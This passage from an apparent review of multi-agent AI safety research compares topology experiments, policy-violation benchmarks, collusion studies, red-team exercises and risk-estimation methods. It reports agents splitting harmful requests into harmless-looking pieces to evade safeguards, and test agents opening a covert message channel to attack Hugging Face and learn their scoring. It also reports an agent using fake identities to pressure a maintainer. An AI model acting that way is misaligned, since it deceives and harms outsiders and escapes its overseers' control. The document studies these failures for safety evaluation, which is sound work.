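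A judge sorted the runs into four outcomes: the team refused while planning, refused after one agent had handed work to another, took some harmful steps, or completed the harmful task. The main measure is the share of runs in which the team completed the harmful task. The researchers corrected the scoring errors they found, then spot-checked a tenth of the remaining logs and found discrepancies in 7% of those. They corrected these too, but the unchecked logs probably contain similar errors, which matter most where the harmful-completion rate is only a few percent.

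### Dividing the work among agents

These are the harmful-completion rates for GPT-4o, a model from 2024 and the only one that the researchers used for their main results in all three environments:

| Configuration | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Coordinator and one executor, loose plan | 5% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Coordinator and one executor, detailed plan | 5% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
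| Coordinator and one executor, one action at a time | 3% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
| Star with two specialists | 38% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Star with three specialists | 27% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Star with four specialists | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain of four specialists | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

On browser tasks, a coordinator with one all-purpose executor did no worse than a single agent, but splitting the browser's actions between two specialists raised the rate from 10% to 38%. This increase of 28 percentage points has a margin of error of about 11 points, if the two sets of runs are treated as independent. On code tasks, a coordinator that sent a detailed plan to just one executor had more than double the single agent's rate.

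Hagag and colleagues also found that the rate on code fell steadily as they added specialists, from 25.6% with two to 17.5% with four, while the rate on browser tasks fell with the third specialist and rose again with the fourth. They suggest that the coding specialists' overlapping tools provide some redundancy. But these differences may be noise, because the 8.1-point fall on code has a margin of error of about 9 points, and the differences among the three browser stars have margins of about 13. The desktop results are weaker still, because with 44 tasks the gap between 4.5% and 9.1% is two tasks.

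### Topology effects that reverse

With GPT-4o, the star was the most dangerous topology on browser tasks, at 31%, versus 16% for the chain and 7% for the mesh. On code, the chain was the most dangerous, at 42.5%, versus 17.5% for the star and 20.6% for the mesh. The star's rate was 15 points above the chain's on browser tasks and 25 points below it on code. This 40-point swing has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

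It's less clear that topology caused it. The coding chain runs from design to code to review to test, as a software team might work. The browser chain runs from clicking to filling in forms to scrolling to opening pages, which doesn't match how people use a browser. The two chains have the same graph but divide the work differently. The star also has a coordinator as well as four specialists, so changing from a star to a chain removes an agent and rewires the others.

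The reversal between environments also rests on a single model. The only other model tested on code was GPT-5.4, which completed at most two of the 160 malicious requests in any topology. On browser tasks, where there are results for all six models, the ranking changes with the model:

| Model, browser tasks | Alone | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
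| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The star is clearly the worst choice for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL. For Llama 70B, the mesh is as bad as the star. For the other three models, the differences are too small to support any ranking. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude in their review that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the model, the protocol, the roles and what the system is meant to protect.

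### Newer models

Hagag and colleagues conclude that teams were more vulnerable than a single agent in most configurations. This holds for 82 of the 132 comparisons in their results, but the models differ a great deal. Teams were more vulnerable in 50 of 60 comparisons with GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B, and in 32 of 72 with GPT-5.4, GPT-5-mini and Sonnet 4. Many of those 32 are differences of one or two tasks. On browser tasks, GPT-5.4 never exceeded 3% and Sonnet 4 never exceeded 7%, however the researchers arranged the agents.

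The desktop is an exception. GPT-5.4 completed 11.4% of the harmful desktop tasks alone and 15.9% with a coordinator and one executor, while GPT-4o completed 4.5% alone. GPT-4o could hardly use a desktop, completing 2% of the ordinary desktop tasks compared with GPT-5.4's 42%. It probably wasn't more cautious, since it refused slightly less often at the planning stage. A low harmful-completion rate may therefore reflect a lack of skill and could rise as models improve.

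Hagag and colleagues guarded against this problem in ORBIT by pairing every attacked run with a run on a harmless task, across about 90 conditions. They also calculated a 95% interval for every rate, and compared conditions task by task where both used the same tasks. For a single browser agent, the harmful-completion rate was 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3% with GPT-5.4, 17% with Qwen3-235B and 27% with Llama 70B. Moving Qwen3-235B from a single agent to a star topology raised its rate from 17% to 36%, an increase of 19 points with an interval of 7 to 31.

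GPT-5.4 in a mesh completed none of the 100 harmful browser tasks and all 42 ordinary ones, so incompetence can't explain its safety there. The evidence for Sonnet 4.6 is much weaker, because its 100% success rate on ordinary tasks as a single agent comes from only five scored tasks.

Hagag and colleagues call the choice of model the largest single factor they measured, though they don't claim this holds beyond the browser tasks. Even on those tasks, adding a defence made about as much difference as changing the model. The models differed by 27 points, and adding a defence to Qwen3-235B's star configuration lowered its rate by 26 to 29 points. One model judged the undefended runs and another judged the defended ones, which may account for part of that reduction. No defence they tested worked against every threat, and one reduced the share of ordinary coding problems the agents solved by 9.2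 points, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.0.

### Memory and ordinary performance

The architecture study also compared private memory with full shared memory, in which every agent sees the others' actions and reasoning. With GPT-4o, the harmful-completion rates were:

| Team | Private memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31% | 33% |
| Browser, mesh | 7% | 8% |
| Code, star | 17.5% | 23.8% |
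| Code, mesh | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 18.2% |

If every change counts, however small, four of the six combinations became more dangerous, one became safer and one stayed the same. Hagag and colleagues count two that worsened, one that improved and three with no effect, apparently because they treat the browser changes of one or two tasks as no change. Their count is more sensible, but even the largest change, 6.3 points for the coding star, is smaller than its margin of error of about 9 points. These results don't establish that shared memory affects misuse in either direction.

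Shared memory appeared to help with ordinary work in one system, the browser mesh, which completed 81% of its ordinary tasks with private memory and 98% with shared memory. Its harmful-completion rate barely changed.

The researchers argue more generally that performance on ordinary tasks does not predict security. On browser tasks, the star with two specialists completed 95% of the ordinary tasks and a single agent completed 93%, but the star was 3.8 times as likely to complete a harmful one. A developer who chose a design by its ordinary performance alone could therefore easily choose a dangerous one. Across all 13 GPT-4o configurations, however, the correlation between ordinary and harmful completion rates is about 0.55 on browser tasks and −0.16 on code, which suggests an inconsistent link rather than none. Teams that did better on ordinary browser tasks also tended to complete more of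 the harmful ones, which makes sense if both require coordination.

### Does risk depend on how much of the goal each agent sees?

Hagag and colleagues suggest that the topology results arise because agents can recognise a harmful request when they see all of it, but not when they see only one small step. In their star topologies, each specialist starts with an empty context and receives only the coordinator's instruction. In the mesh, every agent can see the full goal. In the chain, each agent works from the previous agent's output. Similarly, an agent in the refund team that was told only to enter an account number would be unable to tell that the claim behind it was fraudulent.

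On browser tasks, GPT-4o refused at the planning stage in 78% of runs when the agents were arranged in a mesh and 45% when they were in a star. On coding tasks, where the agents formed a chain and later ones received what looked like an ordinary specification, it refused at that stage in only 8% of runs.

Other results fit this explanation poorly. On code and desktop tasks, the mesh did slightly worse than the star, although its agents saw more of the goal. With Llama 70B on browser tasks, the mesh and star were equally safe, and the chain was safer than both. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but the explanation predicts a sizeable advantage for the mesh, which does not appear in these results.

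The coordinator's behaviour is harder to explain this way. GPT-4o refused 82% to 94% of the harmful browser requests at the planning stage when the coordinator had one executor, but only 40% to 45% when it had specialists. The coordinator receives the user's full request in every star, so a hidden goal can't explain the drop in refusals. Perhaps being told to dispatch small jobs to named specialists made the request seem like routine work, although the coordinator that issued one action at a time to a single executor had a similar job and still refused 82% of the time.

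If visibility were the main cause, shared memory should also have lowered the star's rate, because it let the specialists see the coordinator's reasoning and each other's actions. The rate did not fall on browser or coding tasks.

Hagag and colleagues have not isolated this mechanism, since changing the topology also changed the agents' instructions, their order and the presence of a coordinator. ORBIT can show or hide the user's goal, which would allow a direct test, but none of its published results vary this setting. A researcher could run the same star twice on the same 100 browser tasks, showing the specialists the full request in only one run. If the hidden goal explains the gap between star and mesh, the rate should fall from about 31% to about 7% when the specialists see the full request. A second pair of runs could keep the specialists' view fixed and change only the coordinator's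 instructions.

### Policy violations spread across agents

Sometimes an agent can see the task but doesn't know the rule that forbids it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, give the example of an engineering agent that records a bug fix in a secret project. A marketing agent reads the record and announces the fix in an email to customers. It doesn't know that the project's name is confidential, because only the engineering department has that information.

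Wu and Gong's benchmark, PhantomEcosystem, has 200 workflows with 17 agents in seven parts of an organisation. In 160 of the workflows, completing the task would break a policy, and the other 40 are legitimate. Each agent's instructions contain only the policies that its own department would know. They tested eight models and found violations in 13.8% of the risky workflows with Claude Opus 4.6, 21.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 83.8% with GPT-5.4 and 97.5% with GPT-5.4-mini.

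As a baseline, Wu and Gong wrote a rule-based checker with full access to the policies, the owners of the data and the permitted transfers. It agreed with 98.5% of the benchmark's labels, so the violations can be identified with full information. This doesn't show that the language models would have avoided them with the same information. A natural test would be to give all eight models every department's policies and run the same workflows again. Wu and Gong report that the best models committed almost no violations when data stayed within one department. This suggests that fuller information might help, though those workflows may also have been easier in other ways.

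The exact rates are doubtful because the breakdown by type of violation doesn't match the totals. For Opus 4.6, the breakdown implies a rate of about 4%, not the reported 13.8%. For GPT-5.4, it covers types that make up 100 of the 160 risky workflows and implies about 41 violations among them. Even if all 60 of the others were violations, the rate would be 63%, not the reported 83.8%.

Wu and Gong also don't report how often each model refused the 40 legitimate workflows. A model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%, so Opus 4.6's advantage could come partly from a general tendency to refuse.

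When a workflow combined harmless pieces of data to reveal something sensitive, violation rates were between 60% and 85% for six of the seven models with results, and 15% for Opus 4.6. No single department's policy covers such a case, so an agent would have to recognize the danger itself.

GPT-5.4 performs very differently here than in the architecture study, where it refused nearly all the harmful browser and coding requests. The two results can both be right, because a model can learn to recognise phishing from safety training but can't learn from it which of a company's projects are secret. A model's record of refusing openly harmful requests is therefore a poor guide to whether a team built on it will follow an organisation's private rules.

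### Failures without an attacker

Huang and colleagues removed the harmful request as well. They studied 15 risks in situations such as markets, committees and production lines. For each risk, they built an environment with fixed rules and chose an indicator of failure in advance. They ran every condition repeatedly and changed only one aspect of the interaction, such as the topology, the incentives or whether one agent appeared to have authority. The baseline is therefore the same group of agents under a different condition.

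In one experiment, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. The researchers varied the fee and recorded how often a few agents monopolised the cheap supply. They found that two agents could end up favouring each other and delaying the rest without being told to cooperate. Sellers in a simulated market also drifted towards high prices, although they had no explicit channel for agreeing on them. Warnings often failed to stop such behaviour when it was still profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it.

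The groups also made poor collective judgments. In repeated discussions, the majority's view tended to win even when the moderator initially opposed it. Once one agent appeared to have authority, later agents adopted its position over plans that followed the required standards. Agents performed their assigned roles worst when instructions were moderately ambiguous. They followed clear instructions and adapted to very vague ones, but when instructions were partial, they improvised in ways that clashed with their roles.

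Huang and colleagues describe these failures as frequent, but their frequency depends heavily on the rules of each environment. When a seller is rewarded for profit and faces no penalty for high prices, keeping prices high is a good strategy. The experiment shows that language models can find this strategy without help, but the failure rate could be very different in a market with different customers or penalties.

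This may also explain why ORBIT's colluding developers, unlike these sellers, gained no measurable advantage. Sellers can all profit from higher prices at their customers' expense, but a coalition of developers has to outperform its own colleagues. Neither result supports a general claim about how well language models collude.

### Which results repeat across studies

Both studies by Hagag and colleagues found that a star topology makes weaker models more dangerous on browser tasks. Qwen3-VL scored 9% as a single agent and 37% in a star in one study, and Qwen3-235B scored 17% and 36% in the other. This is useful confirmation, but the studies had overlapping teams and used the same 100 harmful tasks. ORBIT takes the figures for its desktop comparison of topologies from the architecture study, so that comparison is not a replication.

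Rates can differ between studies even when they test the same arrangement of agents. GPT-4o in a star with four specialists completed 17.5% of the malicious coding requests in the architecture study and 11.2% in ORBIT. The difference could be due to chance, but at 11.2% the star would be barely more dangerous than the single agent, at 9.4%. The chain's rate was 42.5%, so a change of that size would still leave it well above the star and the single agent.

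*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that connections matter. It tested eight topologies in three kinds of work with five open-weight models, introducing false information into one connection at a time. On average, the most critical 20% of connections accounted for more than half of the successful attacks. The study tested corrupted messages rather than harmful requests, so it doesn't confirm any ranking of stars, chains and meshes. But it suggests that two teams with the same topology can have different risks, depending on which connection carries information that the other agents can't check.

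The finding that the choice of model matters has the broadest support, since it also appears in OpenART's tests of single agents. But the ranking of models is not stable, as GPT-5.4's results show. The effect of delegation also varies between models. Giving a coordinator one executor and a loose plan lowered GPT-4o's harmful-completion rate on browser tasks from 10% to 5% but raised Qwen3-VL's from 9% to 21%.

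## From a synthetic failure rate to a real-world risk estimate

A shop deciding whether to let its refund team pay customers unsupervised needs to know how much harm to expect over a year. A failure rate from a synthetic collection is only one part of that calculation:

**Expected harm per year = N × Σ (w × p × c)**

N is the number of tasks that agents receive in a year. The sum runs over every combination of system and situation. For each combination, w is its share of all tasks, p is its failure rate, and c is the average damage from a failure.

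Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop handles a million refund requests a year. In the 99% that are routine, the team fails once in 10,000 requests and loses $50 per failure. In the 1% that customers dispute, it fails 2% of the time and loses $400 per failure. Failures on routine requests then cost 990,000 × 0.0001 × $50, or about $5,000 a year, and failures on disputed ones cost 10,000 × 0.02 × $400 = $80,000, which is 94% of the total loss. Experiments on synthetic systems can estimate the failure rates, but the share of requests that are disputed and the loss per failure have to come from the shop's own records.

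A collection's average failure rate also depends on the share of each type of scenario, but its designers chose those shares. For ForesightSafety-SAGE, Jia and colleagues put 67 scenarios in each of 16 risk categories, so each category contributes 6.25% of the average. They also gave equal weight to 12 models and to two sets of instructions, one that trusts the agent to work independently and one that stresses the limits of its authority. On average, agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. The rate exceeded 60% in several categories, so a different mix of categories would give a different average.

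Every scenario also contains a hazard, and a simulated user pushes the agent towards it. If such a situation came up in one in 200 real tasks, and the agent never failed in the others, the overall failure rate would be 47.1% / 200, or about 0.24%. Nobody has measured how often these situations arise in real use.

### Reweighting the results

Reweighting replaces the designers' mix of tasks with the mix found in real use. The researcher calculates a failure rate for each kind of task, multiplies each rate by that kind's share of real use, and adds up the results.

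The topology results from Hagag and colleagues show how much the mix of tasks can matter. Suppose that 90% of the harmful requests a company receives are browser tasks and 10% are coding tasks. With GPT-4o, the star would complete 0.9 × 31% + 0.1 × 17.5% = 29.7% of them, and the chain would complete 0.9 × 16% + 0.1 × 42.5% = 18.7%. If the shares were reversed, the chain would complete more harmful requests than the star.

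| Share of browser tasks | Star | Chain | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.7% | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| 62.5% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 9.8% |
| 38.5% (the mix in the study) | 22.7% | 32.3% | 9.6% |
| 10% | 18.9% | 39.9% | 9.5% |

The two designs are equally dangerous when browser tasks make up 62.5% of all tasks. At that share, b, the star's 15-point disadvantage on browser tasks balances its 25-point advantage on coding tasks (15b = 25(1 − b)). Because of sampling error, the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 88%.

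A researcher who pooled the study's 100 browser requests and 160 coding requests would report that the chain is worse, which would be the wrong advice for the company with 90% browser tasks.

Severity can also change the ranking. If each completed coding request did more than 5.4 times as much damage as a completed browser request, the chain would cause more harm than the star even if 90% of tasks were browser tasks. All these percentages are shares of harmful requests, so if only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the star's 29.7% would be about 0.03% of all requests.

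Reweighting only works if the collection includes every kind of system and situation in real use, because it can't estimate a failure rate for something that nobody tested. It also assumes that agents fail as often on synthetic tasks of each kind as on real ones. For example, a phishing request on a mock website has to be as easy for agents to recognise as one on a real website. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise when the real mix differs from the collection's. If browser tasks made up 90% of real use, the study's 260 requests would give an estimate about as precise as one from 123 equally weighted requests.

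Hagag and colleagues call for evaluating each deployment separately because the effects depend heavily on the model and the task. A company can count its own browser and coding tasks, even though nobody knows the mix across all companies. Researchers can help by publishing the failure rate for each kind of task, so that readers can weight the rates to match their own mix.

### Deployments with no counterpart

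When part of real use has no counterpart in the collection, researchers can still calculate limits on the overall rate. Suppose the collection covers 70% of deployments and the failure rate there is 2%. The covered deployments contribute 0.7 × 2% = 1.4 percentage points. If the other 30% of deployments never fail, the overall rate is 1.4%, and if they always fail, it is 31.4%. In general, with coverage k and a measured rate p,

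**kp ≤ overall rate ≤ kp + (1 − k)**

Running more scenarios of the kinds already covered would make the 2% estimate more precise, but the limits would still be 30 percentage points apart. To guarantee an overall rate below 5% without further assumptions, the collection would have to cover about 97% of deployments.

It's very unlikely that every uncovered deployment fails. If a researcher assumes that they fail at most 10% of the time, the upper limit falls to 1.4% + 3% = 4.4%. But the researcher must justify that assumption, because the uncovered deployments may be unusually risky. For example, groups of agents that belong to different companies are harder to include in a collection and harder for any one company to control. The coverage figure is also a guess, because nobody has a census of deployed systems.

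### Failures too rare to observe

Suppose a failure never occurs in 10,000 runs. If its true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. For n runs, the bound is close to 3/n, so here it is about 0.03%.

If the 10,000 runs are the related ones from the earlier example, their effective sample size is 326 and the upper bound rises to about 0.9%. For the shop's million requests, this raises the upper bound from 300 failures a year to about 9,000. For conclusions about agents in general, the effective sample size of 77 would give an upper bound of 3.8%.

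Researchers also can't estimate the correlation from a set of runs without failures, because there is no variation to measure. They have to use a value from a more common failure and hope that the rare one clusters to a similar degree.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn against treating the absence of failures as evidence of safety. They recommend looking for rare failures by deliberately disturbing the system rather than by repeating ordinary runs. This finds more failures, but it doesn't show how often they would occur naturally, because the researchers caused the disturbances.

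Researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence when they know what triggers a failure. Suppose the refund team pays twice in 10% of the runs in which the payment system goes down. If the shop's logs show an outage during one request in 5,000, the rate of double payments from this cause is 10% / 5,000 = 0.002%. Measuring that rate directly would take tens of thousands of runs for each expected failure, but a few hundred runs with a simulated outage can estimate the 10% fairly well. This method can't estimate the risk from triggers that nobody has thought of.

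### Exercises with live agents

Failure records from ordinary deployments would be the best check on a synthetic estimate. Without them, researchers can use exercises in which people attack working agents.

In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and lasting memory, and let them talk to people and to one another on a chat server. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail and found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, someone other than its owner asked an agent to keep a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting the relevant email, so it disabled its whole email client, but the secret was still recoverable. In another, an agent, without being asked, gave a second agent a link to instructions that an outsider could edit.

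A generated collection could have contained much of this. The email case needs only an agent, an owner, an outsider and a missing tool. The agents' ability to rewrite their own instructions would have been harder to include, because the specification could then change every day.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how common they are. Their twenty participants were looking for weaknesses, so they were not a sample of ordinary users. The agents also had more access than usual, and their software's security advice warns against letting untrusted people contact agents directly.

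Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a larger system, an internal platform where more than 100 agents represented different people. The agents posted in forums, messaged and traded with one another, and had weeks of conversation history. In one test, a single message spread through all six agents in the test group, each of which disclosed private data and passed the message on. It circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 model calls. In another test, a false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which made up evidence to support it.

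Six agents is a normal size for a synthetic team, so a collection of synthetic workflows could have included the message that spread. All six disclosures came from that one message, so they are closer to one observation than to six, and six out of six is not a reliable failure rate. The accusation would be harder to reproduce because it depended on a voting system, dozens of agents and reputations that had developed over weeks, while most synthetic teams have two to ten agents with no shared history.

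### Three incidents

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews three cases in which harm or attempted harm involved several agents. Anderson wrote it for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on interactions among AI systems.

The oldest of the three incidents is a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, which other Claude agents carried out. A generated collection could more easily have contained this incident than the other two, because the star topologies that Hagag and colleagues tested also turn a harmful request into small instructions for specialists. But the attackers divided the work to get past the safeguards, which the coordinator in the experiments was not trying to do.

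The second case began as a test in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a server that supplied software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test would score them.

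A specification would have described this as a set of single agents with no connections between them, not as a multi-agent system. But once 1,200 agents shared a message board, there were 1,200 × 1,199, or about 1.4 million, possible routes from one agent to another.

A collection built on simulated tools could hardly have contained this incident, because the agents used flaws in real software that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Running real software in containers might have exposed the flaws, but only if the containers shared a server, and researchers usually keep containers separate so that the runs are independent.

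Automatic filtering would also have removed the tasks that seem to have started the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. SynthTools keeps only tasks that an agent has already completed, and OpenART requires at least one way to finish. Researchers who want to study this kind of failure should include some impossible tasks and record whether the agent stops.

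The third case was also a test. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious run, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

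The overall rate of 10 in 122, or 8%, again depends on the designers' weights. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, so its rate was 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had one such run in 35, and the other five models had none in 44. Even the 21% is hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent: some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI had also given the agents open internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

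A collection could include a simulated maintainer for an agent to deceive only if its designers expected the agent to leave the assigned network and look for a maintainer. AISI, whose job is to test such agents, did not expect that.

### Unplanned connections

The OpenAI and AISI cases suggest that specifications could list possible arrows as well as intended ones. A possible arrow is any place that one agent can write to and another can read, such as a package server, a code repository or a shared calendar. Researchers could then compare the same team's failure rate when the agents share that resource and when they have separate copies of it. A difference would show that the connection matters, even if nobody intended it to carry messages.

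Unplanned connections also affect risk calculations. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, there will be about one failure a day. If they all copy one another, there will usually be none, but on one day in 10,000 they will all fail together. Both cases average one failure a day.

The damage may be very different, because a company can repair one wrong payment a day more easily than 10,000 at once. Anderson argues that AI companies underestimate this kind of correlated failure. To include it in the risk formula, researchers have to treat a simultaneous failure as a separate situation with its own probability and damage, which tests that run each agent alone don't measure.

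### Attackers who adapt

Reweighting assumes that situations arise in fixed proportions regardless of what the system does, but an attacker can look for the situation in which the system is weakest. If an attacker can send either browser or coding requests to the GPT-4o teams, the relevant rate is 31% for the star and 42.5% for the chain, whatever the usual mix of tasks.

Attackers can also try again. If an attack works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. An attack success rate is therefore hard to use without the number of attempts and the attacker's budget.

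Some collections include an attacker that responds to the agent. In ForesightSafety-SAGE, for example, GPT-5.4 writes each message after seeing what the agent has done, for up to four turns. This is more realistic than a fixed list of messages, but a real attacker doesn't have to stop after four turns and can use what worked on one target against the next.

Attackers can also change the team. On Microsoft's platform, an attacker registered three agents that vouched for one another, so a cautious agent that tried to verify a request ended up asking another of the attacker's agents. A synthetic collection that fixes the team's members before each run includes this attack only if its designers planned for it.

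### Where the weights matter less

Synthetic evidence is strongest when the conclusion doesn't depend on how common each situation is. A single run is enough to show that a failure is possible, as long as an error in the simulation didn't cause it. Huang and colleagues, for instance, used simulated sellers to show that agents can keep prices high without an explicit agreement.

Comparisons between designs can also hold for any mix of tasks. With GPT-4o, a single agent completed fewer harmful requests than the star on both browser and coding tasks. If the two designs rank in the same order on real tasks, the single agent is safer for every mix of the two task types, and a developer can choose between the designs without knowing the exact mix.

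Synthetic collections are also useful for testing detectors, because researchers can measure how well a detector catches each kind of failure and later weight the results by how often each kind really occurs. Such tests can be fairer than replaying a known incident. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from that incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well they would detect the next one. Injected failures that the monitors' developers had never seen would be a better test, if the failures were realistic enough.

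### Safety factors

To allow for the gap between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate in simulation, p, by a safety factor, n, to estimate the rate in deployment. They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a restricted environment and a larger one for a complex setting. If the refund team fails in 2% of simulated disputes and the shop chooses a factor of 5, it should plan for failures in 10% of real disputes.

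This is better than using the simulated rate unchanged, but choosing 5 is a judgement. The method also breaks down when the simulation produces no failures, since zero times any factor is zero. It would have given an estimate of zero in the smart-home comparison by Zhan and colleagues, where the simulator had no failures in 240 trials while the camera recorded 42. Multiplying the upper bound on the simulated rate would be more sensible. With an effective sample size of 326 and a factor of 5, no observed failures would give a planning figure of about 4.6%.

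The true factor can also be below 1, because tests often remove safeguards that deployed systems have. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with production ChatGPT's software and system prompt. Multiplying the test rate by a safety factor of 5 would have moved the estimate further from the production rate.

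Researchers could choose the factor less arbitrarily by comparing past predictions with what happened. OpenAI did this for chat models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, its researchers checked forecasts from replayed conversations against the new model's behaviour after release. According to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the work used about 1.3 million conversations, and the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the prediction would typically be 15 or about 7. The worst errors were about tenfold.

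For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts predicted it 54% of the time, little better than chance. The replays probably did well because they started from real traffic, so the situations were already in roughly the right proportions.

Using 1.5 or 10 as the safety factor for a team of agents would be a mistake. In their post on the study, the researchers call tool use by agents the hardest case, because what happens next depends on files, networks and other services outside the conversation. Outsiders also lack access to the real traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* explores using WildChat, a public collection of conversations, as a substitute, but no comparable public record exists for teams of agents with different owners.

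In its call for research proposals, *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for testbeds with a principled account of when to trust their conclusions, and for methods of checking the testbeds against deployment data. Either would make a safety factor much easier to defend.

### Moving to real use in stages

Reid and colleagues also recommend increasing a system's exposure to the real world gradually:

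1. Simple simulations, to get a first idea of how the agents interact.
2. Sandboxed tests with realistic constraints, isolated from the outside world.
3. A small pilot with real users, extra safeguards and more human oversight.
4. Full deployment with monitoring for both known and unexpected failures.

Each stage's results check those of the stage before. If the refund team fails in 2% of disputes in the sandbox and 8% in the pilot, the shop should find out why before going further. It could also estimate its own safety factor as 8% / 2% = 4, although a small pilot would leave a wide margin of error.

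A pilot provides little evidence about rare failures. If the team handles 1,000 independent requests without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. Reid and colleagues point out that the extra oversight in a pilot can also hide problems. If an employee corrects the refund agent before the money leaves the account, the record will show a correct payment. The shop should therefore log what the agents proposed as well as what happened.

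Early stages may be less safe than this plan assumes. The Hugging Face attack came from agents in sandboxes, and the AISI agents reached real people during a test. In both cases, the researchers had removed safeguards that a public product would have. A sandboxed test of a capable model therefore needs live monitoring and a way to stop the run. AISI and OpenAI have both since strengthened these controls.

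The evidence also goes out of date. Reid and colleagues advise treating an agent with a new tool or a reworded prompt as a different agent, because small changes can alter how a team behaves. A shop that updates its refund team every month would have little time to complete all four stages between updates.
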